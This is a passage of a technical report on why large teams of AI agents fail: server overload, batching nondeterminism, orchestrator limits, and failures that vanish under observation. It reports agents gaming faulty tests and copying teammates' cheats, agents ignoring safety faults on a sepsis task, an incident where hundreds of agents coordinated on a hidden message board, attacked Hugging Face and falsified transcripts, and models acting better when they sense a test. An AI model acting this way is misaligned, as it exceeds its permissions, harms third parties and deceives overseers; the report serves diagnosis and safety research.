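| Off | Off | 72–75% | 8–9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| On | Off | 0% | None within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15% | None within 12 minutes |

With retries on, each request turned into four, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. Cancellation didn't remove the wasted work because each retry went to the back of a queue about 120 seconds long and typically reached the front less than half a second before its deadline. The server began to process the prompt, the client timed out, and the next retry joined the back of the queue.

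After a smaller burst, at 150 per cent of capacity, all three models that Zhang and Wang tested recovered despite the retries. That burst left the server with about 54 seconds of extra work, well within the clients' 120-second limit, while the larger one left about 182 seconds. A load test with a slightly smaller burst than the real one could therefore give false reassurance.

The best fix was to connect a retry to the original request if the server was still working on it. Every request then got an answer, though some came late. Limiting the number of retries also restored the service, but about half of the requests from the burst never got an answer.

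### Overload without retries

Agents can cause a similar failure even if they never retry. An agent sends its whole, growing conversation to the model at every step. To save work, servers keep the intermediate results for text they have already processed, which is called *prefix caching*. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) tested one server with a conversation of about 21,600 tokens. Processing the prompt took roughly 0.15 seconds with the stored results and two seconds without them.

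The server has limited memory for these results. If too many agents are active, it discards one agent's results to make room for another's, and must then reprocess the first agent's entire conversation at its next step. This slows every agent down and keeps it in the system longer, so more agents compete for the memory at once.

Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests. Both runs in a pair received the same agent sessions at the same times, but one also received a burst of roughly 16 extra sessions over five minutes. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst deteriorated, and it stayed that way until the test ended 70 minutes after the burst. The share of prompt text that the server could reuse fell from 95 to about 12 per cent, and more than 100 sessions were in progress at the end, compared with fewer than ten in the healthy runs. In two pairs both runs deteriorated, and in one pair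 neither did.

The number of agents did not determine the outcome. Bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions pushed the server into this state, while a burst of 17 did not. Two runs deteriorated without a burst, so ordinary fluctuations in arrivals can also be enough. A failed job may therefore succeed when an engineer repeats it with the same number of agents, even though nobody has fixed the problem.

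Holding back new sessions may not be enough to end an overload. When Huang and Liu tried it, only two of eight runs recovered, and those took more than 20 minutes. When they paused some of the sessions already in progress, all seven runs recovered within about six minutes. Someone who stops launching agents and sees no improvement might wrongly conclude that load wasn't the problem.

Both experiments used single servers and artificial workloads. Large providers spread requests over many servers and can add capacity, which may prevent such a collapse or move it elsewhere.

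Slow answers also lengthen the read-to-write window. In the earlier model of fifty coding agents, the window was two minutes and each operation took four. If slow answers lengthened these to four and six minutes, the expected number of stale reads would rise from 6.1 to about 8.1 per run. An overloaded server could therefore cause a broken function call, although the code would show only the conflict between the two agents.

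### Why server traffic can change an answer

A busy server can also change a model's answer without causing an error or a noticeable delay. *Temperature* sets how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time.

In practice, a model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

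Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A model computes the score of every possible next token through many additions. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the GPU divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size. More traffic can make the batch larger, which can change the order of the additions and slightly change the scores.

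A tiny rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the most likely token stays ahead. But it can swap two tokens that are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Each new token depends on the previous ones, so after a swap the rest of the text may differ too.

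Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab replaced the model's calculations with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out the same. Some serving systems now offer this. The researchers reject, for this case, the common explanation that the GPU's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. When they repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

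How often batch size changes the scores depends on details that a user can't see. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports tests of a small Qwen model on one type of GPU. With texts of 256 tokens, batch size changed the gap between the scores of competing tokens at about 54 per cent of steps. With 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes tested changed the gap. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed it at about 54 per cent of steps, but a batch of 32 never did. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model always repeats its answers. These percentages count changes in the gap, and perhaps only a small share of those changes lead to a different token.

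Server traffic can change a model's answer through prefix caching as well as batch size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compares runs with and without prefix caching on requests sent one at a time, so that batch size cannot vary. Caching changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can alter the result. An overloaded server that loses its cached results, as in Huang and Liu's experiments, may therefore answer differently as well as more slowly.

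### From a different token to a different action

A different token can lead an agent to take a different action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives the same message in several runs. It may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third. The agent's next step builds on the result of that action, so the runs can come to differ even more.

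Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect in 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. In ten identical rounds at temperature zero, one agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 per cent of the tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. Scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the models' usual settings.

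Bjarnason and colleagues did not separate batch size from other causes, such as tools that respond at different speeds. *Instability Floors* (2026) provides more specific evidence, citing measurements in which hardware and batch configuration alone changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. In its own tests at temperature zero, three of four local models stopped varying between runs, but a model on a hosted service still varied.

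None of these measurements shows that larger batches make answers worse on average, since a rounding difference can just as well turn a wrong answer into a right one. Batch size is therefore a good explanation for a failure that doesn't return when an engineer repeats the same request on a quiet server, but not for a failure rate that rises steadily with the number of agents. A steady rise is more likely to come from rejected requests, slow answers or conflicts over files.

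### The orchestrator as a bottleneck

Even if every worker gets its answers on time, the results have to pass through one orchestrator with a limited context window. If each worker returns a 4,000-token report, five reports take up 20,000 tokens, but fifty take up 200,000, which is too many for a 128,000-token window.

The system then has to leave something out. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) describes an orchestrator with a fixed token budget. When it focuses on one agent, it keeps that agent's information in full and shortens the entries of less urgent agents until everything fits. In the example of the renamed function, this could cut agent B's note that `load_user` is now `fetch_user`. The orchestrator would then lack the information it needs to warn agent A.

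An orchestrator also has limited time. If it handles reports one at a time and spends 30 seconds on each, five reports take two and a half minutes and fifty take 25 minutes. By the time it reads the last one, other workers may have changed the files that the report describes, so the orchestrator would base its decision on a stale read.

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), a software engineer at Thoughtworks, describes running into trouble with only four workers, which were changing one code base and returning their results out of order. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, but the tool returned a worker's complete record instead of a short summary, adding tens of thousands of tokens to the orchestrator's context. A second check did the same. Both records stayed in the context for the rest of the session and competed for the model's attention with the information it needed.

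The orchestrator later judged that these checks had used more resources than the four agents' duplicated work. Garg had no measurements to confirm this and treats it as a hypothesis. Garg's new rules for the orchestrator include preferring two to four workers at a time and never fetching a full record to answer a simple question.

*OrchBench* (2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent on simulated work under different context limits. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the teams' average quality score was 0.302 higher, because the single agent repeatedly had to compress its context. With 128,000 tokens, the teams' average advantage shrank to 0.007, and they did worse in 82 per cent of the comparisons. Once everything fits into one context window, passing information between agents mainly adds a risk of losing some of it.

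On the largest problems, with 100 subtasks, the teams were still 0.362 ahead at the highest limit, but they were behind on problems with 10, 20 and 50 subtasks. Results from small jobs may therefore be a poor guide to large ones, in either direction. The scores cover whole teams, so they do not measure how much information gets lost at the orchestrator.

How easily an engineer can reproduce such a loss depends on how the orchestrator makes room in its context window. If it always shortens the least urgent reports, the same fifty reports will lose the same lines every time, so the engineer can repeat the failure by running fifty workers again. If it instead drops whatever arrives after the window is full, the missing report will come from whichever worker happened to be slowest in that run.

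## Do agents behave differently in large unsupervised groups?

Collisions and overloaded services can spoil the work of agents that each do their own job properly. A team can also fail without either, because its members make worse decisions than one agent would alone. Suppose agent C is working on another part of the code base, runs the program and sees that the call to `load_user` is broken. If C were responsible for the whole program, it would probably fix the call. In a team, C may leave it alone because the file belongs to agent A.

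### Nobody checks the whole program

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between missing sick patients and overspending. The researchers gave the task to a single agent in one version and, in the other, to a manager that split the work among eight coders who could not message each other. In a second task, a news recommender, the goals of avoiding misinformation and attracting views conflicted.

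The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles free of misinformation. Most entries are based on about 30 runs of each version.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
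| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis gap amounts to 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 in the test data. It also had the smallest gap on the news task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent in a run had tried the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and attempted a fix. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though a team had nine agents that could have done them. Agents in teams were also more likely to ignore a problem they had seen, explain it away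 or leave it to someone else.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84 per cent of the original difference. On the news task they account for only 16 per cent, and even that could be due to chance. The sepsis figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the experimenters observed them and did not assign them. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels.

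Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help, and neither did group chats, mutual reviews or an instruction to report concerns to the manager. On the sepsis task, naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the teams' average by 26 points, to about the level of the single agents. On the news task, a lead alone made almost no difference, but a lead together with a written safety specification from the manager closed about two-thirds of the gap. A lead who can edit everyone's files also adds another writer to the shared state, which could cause some extra collisions.

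Every team had nine agents, and no person supervised either version. The experiment therefore shows an effect of dividing the work among agents, but not whether fifty agents would do worse than nine.

### Fewer agents act in larger teams

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used teams of different sizes, though the agents worked for different people. In one of four simulated settings, between four and 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight. The jobs shared a token budget that was too small to run them all. In one scenario, they needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The agents could message each other and had to work out which jobs mattered most.

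Teams based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single coordinator that handled all the researchers' requests. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 (from about 2.6 agents to 1.6) and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol (from about 3.3 agents to 4).

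The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only reason. Staying out can be sensible when there isn't enough for everyone. But adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size, which suggests the teams had lacked someone to set priorities.

Missing information does not explain every failure in a second setting, a fully booked clinic. Each agent acted for one caller and had to get any urgent patient a same-day appointment by moving a routine one. In some scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. For 80 per cent of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Clearer instructions, including a rule against offering alternatives to a same-day visit, raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios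 from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator.

### How one agent's cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most based on GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

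When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of four and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than to being in a team. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, while only 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in a team without it.

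Teammates' past behaviour had a much larger effect. In later rounds, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid confirmed the effect by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

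Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unmarked cheat, compared with 82 per cent for a cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in a network where each could see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, and the rest in 2 per cent. But a bad example does not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

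### Does the number of agents matter by itself?

Vaid tested team size separately, using teams of seven and 256 whose members had no earlier work to look at. Size made practically no difference to cheating. None of the 155 agents in the small teams cheated, and two of the 159 in the large teams did.

Size can still matter indirectly, because a larger team is more likely to contain at least one agent that cheats. The average share of cheating agents would be the same in teams of any size if agents didn't copy each other, but copying can turn one cheating agent into dozens. An engineer would then see some runs with no cheating and others in which nearly every agent cheats, even though each agent's own inclination to cheat is the same in all of them.

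There is also evidence of a direct effect of group size in a much simpler setting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups in which random pairs of agents repeatedly chose one of two words and scored if their words matched. The larger the group, the more reliably it settled on one particular word. For one pair of words, a lone agent based on Llama preferred the first, but groups of six or more preferred the second. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

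*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a smaller change in groups of 20 to 500 agents that influence each other's opinions. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger. Choosing words and opinions is very different from editing a code base, but these results are a reason not to assume that a group of fifty will behave like a group of five.

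### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents going wrong together happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

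About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers. Most hoped to learn how OpenAI graded the benchmark. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

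Some of this behaviour required a group. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. The newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of the 30 agents the investigators sampled, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. During the attack, agents specialised, and several took on coordinating the others. When one agent's run ended, others could carry on using the knowledge it had gathered.

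Agents also took risks for each other. Some ran experiments that could end their own run or make their task unsolvable, to learn more about the grader and their surroundings. Coordinators looked for volunteers who had little time left or who thought they would fail anyway, and sometimes pressed those who hesitated. Such an experiment is usually pointless for an agent working alone, because nobody is left to use the result. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

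Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase took part, and the investigators describe only one that refused entirely. They found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one. One of the agents that considered it thought reporting wasn't its task, which resembles the diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task. Another saw no user it could tell.

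The agents had some human oversight, but it did not stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to an earlier message board but decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI adds that one of its teams had noticed such a board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know it existed. A run can therefore count as unsupervised even if it triggers alerts, when nobody understands them in time.

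### Why the incident doesn't isolate group size

It would be easy to conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face because there were so many of them. But several other conditions could have produced much of the same behaviour:

- Many tasks were impossible. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.
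- The agents were unusually persistent. Some could run for days, and OpenAI reports that those behind the incident used a very large amount of reasoning.
- About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Unauthorised communication had already become more common during a training run that contributed to this model.
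- OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, which may have made them more willing to accept assignments from strangers.

Other conditions also changed along with the number of agents on the board. OpenAI launched agents in waves, and those that arrived on 10 and 11 July found a board full of tools, discoveries and coordinators. They joined the attack quickly, but this could be because the group was large, because knowledge had accumulated or because someone had just found a way in.

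A large launch also makes rare events likely, even if scale doesn't change how any agent behaves. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A test with fifty agents would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a board, but a launch of 30,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

The investigation can't separate these explanations, because almost all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had found the board. It had no comparison group with the same model, tasks and time limits but no contact. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, and left much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Some transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. The main events are well documented, but the accounts of why agents acted as they did are less certain.

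A clearer test would give copies of one model the same tasks and time, and vary only how many could communicate with each other. Repeating it with solvable tasks would show whether the group makes agents break rules or mainly helps agents already looking for a way to cheat. Human supervision would need a separate comparison, because none of the three experimental studies varied it and agents may act differently when they recognise a test.

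### Would slowing the agents down help?

Spacing out the agents' work reduces timing faults. If every coding agent finished reading, writing and saving before the next one started, the collision over `load_user` could not happen. Even a pause helps. In the earlier model of fifty agents, an extra four minutes between operations would halve the expected number of stale reads, from 6.1 to about 3 per run. (Slowing every step equally would not help, because the agents would write less often but their read-to-write windows would grow to match.)

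Separating agents' work or slowing them down probably won't stop them from copying a cheat or ignoring a fault in another agent's part. Vaid's agents worked in rounds, each on a private copy of the problem, so they could not overwrite each other's code, but cheating still spread. None of these studies tested whether slowing agents down improved their decisions. However, a coding agent that thinks testing the whole program is another agent's job has no reason to change its mind just because it has more time.

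The two kinds of failure can look alike from outside. In another setting from Paliskara and colleagues, personal assistants placed a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request. In 94 to 99 per cent of the completed team runs, somebody sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent did that agent have the request in its context when it placed the order. This is an order violation, like the late correction. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded with no change, and 47 per cent succeeded when only a lead could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73 per cent. A lead had helped the teams that shared a token budget, where the problem was that nobody set priorities.

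Both kinds can also occur in one run. On the message board at OpenAI, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. A longer wait would have given them time to reply, but more than 90 per cent of the agents active during the attack had chosen to take part.

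## Why do these failures vanish when someone watches?

Suppose a run with fifty coding agents fails overnight. In the morning, an engineer turns on detailed logging, restarts the same job with five agents and approves each edit, and the program works. The morning run differs from the overnight run in several ways. Logging changes the timing, there are fewer agents, approvals change the order of their steps, the model gives different answers, and some agents may notice that a person is checking. The smaller team and the different answers would have the same effect if nobody were watching.

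### Delays from logging and debuggers

Running a debugger or writing logs takes time, which can change the order in which concurrent activities reach the same data. In *A debugger for concurrent programs*, Gait (1985) described the probe effect as the possibility that a debugger hides the coordination errors programmers use it to find. Gait planted such errors in example programs, and the debugger helped locate them despite the effect. Gait's *A Probe Effect in Concurrent Programs* (1986) is devoted to the subject.

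Even a print statement can make a failure vanish. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) explains that printing can greatly change a program's timing and accidentally coordinate threads that print to the same console. Recording tools can interfere more. Kasikci, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Lazy Diagnosis of In-Production Concurrency Bugs*, note that Mozilla's recorder, rr, runs a program's threads one at a time, so it may hide bugs that occur only when threads run in parallel. *Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency* adds that it matters how evenly a tool slows a program down. If tracing delays one thread more than another, the two may reach shared data in a different order.

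A delay matters only if it is long enough to change the order of two events. In *OSCAR*, Luna (2022) gives the example of a shop that serves one client every five minutes and updates each client's record in two separate steps. A pause between the steps can mix up two clients' data only if it lasts at least five minutes.

Kasikci and colleagues measured the critical time gaps between events for 54 concurrency bugs in 13 conventional software systems and found averages between 0.15 and 3.5 milliseconds. Logging can easily add a few milliseconds of delay, which is enough to cover such a gap.

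Agent A's read-to-write window was two minutes. If logging delays agent B's rename by five milliseconds, the rename misses the window only if it would otherwise have fallen in the last five milliseconds, a chance of about 1 in 24,000. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey similarly compared logging time with communication time in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay* (1987). When processes communicate through slow, infrequent messages, copying a message into a log takes little time compared with sending it, but the time spent logging can matter when processes share memory and communicate often.

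Milliseconds can still matter in some parts of an agent system:

- **Tool code.** When LangGraph's ToolNode starts several tool calls at once, a log entry in one tool may be enough to change which of them finishes first.
- **Bursts of requests.** Suppose fifty agents send a request at the same moment, but each must first write to a shared log, which takes 20 milliseconds. The requests now leave over a full second. This could satisfy a service that limits requests per second, but would make little difference to a limit per minute.

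Some monitoring is also much slower than logging. A second model that reviews every step can add seconds to each one and send extra requests to a service that may already be busy.

A short delay may also put a request in a different batch on the server, which may change the model's answer. But the new answer can be better or worse, so batching doesn't explain why failures would consistently disappear when someone watches.

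### A serving fault that debugging tools changed

Observation can also change how the model's servers behave. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. An August 2025 update to the servers for some of Anthropic's Claude models exposed the bug. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the highest-scoring tokens. For certain batch sizes and settings, this method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on unrelated details such as which operations ran before and after the method and whether debugging tools were on.

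The failure may have vanished because the debugging tools changed how the compiler translated the program. The postmortem doesn't attribute the disappearance to a delay. InfoQ (2025) reports that heavy demand caused none of the three faults in the postmortem, including this one.

Anthropic withdrew the update for its Sonnet 4 model as a precaution, even though its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. A customer running a team of agents would have even less evidence, because customers can't inspect the provider's servers.

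### Fewer agents and a different setup

Fifty agents cost more to run than five and produce more text than one person can read, so an engineer has good reasons to debug with only a few. But a single agent has no other agent to collide with, and with five, the earlier model predicts only occasional stale reads.

A small rerun can also miss faults that involve no interaction between agents. Another of Anthropic's 2025 faults sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. At its worst, it affected 16 per cent of requests, and a conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. If each agent in a team of fifty had a 16 per cent chance of starting on such a server, about eight would land on one, and a run with none would be extremely rare. An engineer who restarted just one agent would have an 84 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

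The system that engineers test may also differ from the one that failed. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. The agent kept working while losing more and more of the record of why it had made its earlier choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. Finding and confirming the cause took them more than a week.

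The bug also required a session to sit idle for an hour. An engineer debugging a session is unlikely to leave it alone that long, but an unattended agent might do so while waiting for a slow job to finish.

### How approval changes the schedule

Approval can prevent conflicts between agents or cause more of them, depending on when the agents read the files.

If agents take turns, and each gets approval and saves its work before the next one reads anything, no agent can read stale data. Monitoring software can have a similar effect. *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring Technical Report* (2024) explains that locking each action while recording it forces simultaneous actions into a single order and changes the program's behaviour.

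In another arrangement, all the agents read files and write edits in parallel, then queue for approval. Suppose one engineer reviews the edits from the fifty agents in the earlier model, spending 30 seconds on each. The agents produce edits faster than the engineer can approve them, so each agent gets an approval only once every 25 minutes and spends about 21 of those minutes in the queue. When it saves an edit, 23 minutes have passed since it last read the file.

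| | No approval | Parallel work, then approval | One agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 21 hours |
| Read-to-write window | 2 minutes | 23 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Edits saved per minute | 12.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Expected stale reads | 6.1 | 11 | 0 |

With parallel work, approval nearly doubles the number of stale reads. About 45 edits by other agents fall between an agent's read and its save, compared with about 25 without approval. The engineer may catch some conflicts, but A's call to `load_user` looks correct to anyone who doesn't remember approving B's rename 20 minutes earlier. With only five agents, the engineer can keep up, and approval barely changes the number of conflicts.

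Approval also means that agents in the parallel arrangement complete about a sixth as many edits per minute, so they probably send far fewer requests to the model's servers. Failures caused by request limits could therefore disappear while conflicts over files become more common. These figures come from a simple model in which every approval takes the same time, so real teams may behave differently.

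The engineer may also reject a bad edit that would have gone through overnight. In that case, the agent makes the same mistake in both runs, and a record of rejected edits would reveal it.

### New answers in every run

A failure can also vanish when the engineer repeats the run with the same team, the same logging and no approvals, because the model may answer differently. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders unchanged, and many succeeded.

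Some bugs are in ordinary code but appear only when the model gives certain answers. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these *agent-reactive bugs*. They depend on both the model's output and the *harness*, the software that interprets this output, runs the tools and manages the context window.

In one case, a model using Google's Gemini-CLI put backticks (`) in its description of a code change. The harness passed the description to the command shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, so those words disappeared from the description. The fault in the harness is a Bohrbug, but an engineer who reruns the agent may see nothing wrong, because the model may not write any backticks this time.

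In another case, an orchestrator in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started a worker with a copy of its own conversation and an instruction to treat the next message as its task. The worker's model ignored the instruction, behaved like a second orchestrator and tried to start workers of its own. If the model follows the instruction in the next run, the failure does not recur.

Chen and colleagues examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports about Codex, Gemini-CLI and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. They classified 255 of them (8.4 per cent) as agent-reactive. In 108 of those, the agent seemed to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. The most common triggers were answers that ignored instructions (67 cases), unexpected values passed to a tool (62) and messages in a format the harness could not handle (49). Users may never notice a wrong result without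 a warning, so bug reports probably understate how common these bugs are.

The same kind of answer can cause different failures in different harnesses. Unexpected tool values crashed LangChain in 11 of 12 cases. In Gemini-CLI, they led to a retry loop in 13 of 29 cases, often because the harness returned the error to the model and let it try again.

Some of these bugs also appear only after a long conversation or when the files are in a particular state, which a short test may never reach. In another Codex case, the harness shortened a long conversation and left out the edits the agent had already made. The agent then drew up a new plan as if it had just started. Chen and colleagues recommend saving the answer or context that triggered a bug and reusing it in tests, so that developers can check a repair without waiting for the model to repeat the answer.

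Users and developers often disagree about whether to fix the model or the harness. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file, a failure that resembles a lost update in a database. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying an edit, as database validation does. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

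Chance can also make a useless change seem to fix a failure. If a failure occurs in one run out of ten, a rerun with extra logging has a 90 per cent chance of success even if the logging has no effect. Conventional concurrency bugs can be rarer. Kasikci and colleagues had to run some programs a few thousand times before the bug appeared, although their measurements added less than a microsecond per run.

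### Agents that recognise a test

A model can react to an observer only if something in its context window points to one. Agents can't notice software that records their steps in a file none of them reads. They may notice an approval step, because the harness often tells an agent that a person has to accept its edit. Invented names, an unusually tidy code base or an obvious temptation to cheat can also suggest to a model that it is being tested.

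Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Developers discuss this problem in the system cards for new models, and outside evaluators look for it too. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, but counting these remarks gives only a rough idea of how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

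The idea that agents behave better when they recognize a test is a poor explanation for the broken call to `load_user`, because Agent A doesn't know about the rename and would make the same mistake whether or not it expected a person to check. The explanation is more plausible when an agent knowingly cheats or ignores a fault in another agent's work. Vaid's agents cheated more when told which code the system would accept, but this is only indirect evidence because the instruction didn't mention an observer.

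Agents that expect someone to check their work don't always behave better, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

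## How can load, timing, missing supervision and chance be told apart?

The engineer who reran the overnight job with five agents, extra logging and an approval step changed several conditions at once. The rerun succeeded, but it could not show which change had mattered. A *factorial experiment* varies each condition separately and tries every combination. For the coding agents, it needs three factors with two settings each:

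- a fan-out of five or fifty
- agents that start together or five seconds apart
- a person who approves every edit, or nobody

This makes eight conditions. Changing one factor at a time would take fewer, but could miss a failure that needs two factors together. For example, fifty agents might exceed a request limit only if they all start at once. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline of five supervised agents with staggered starts would never test fifty agents starting together.

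### Keeping the work the same

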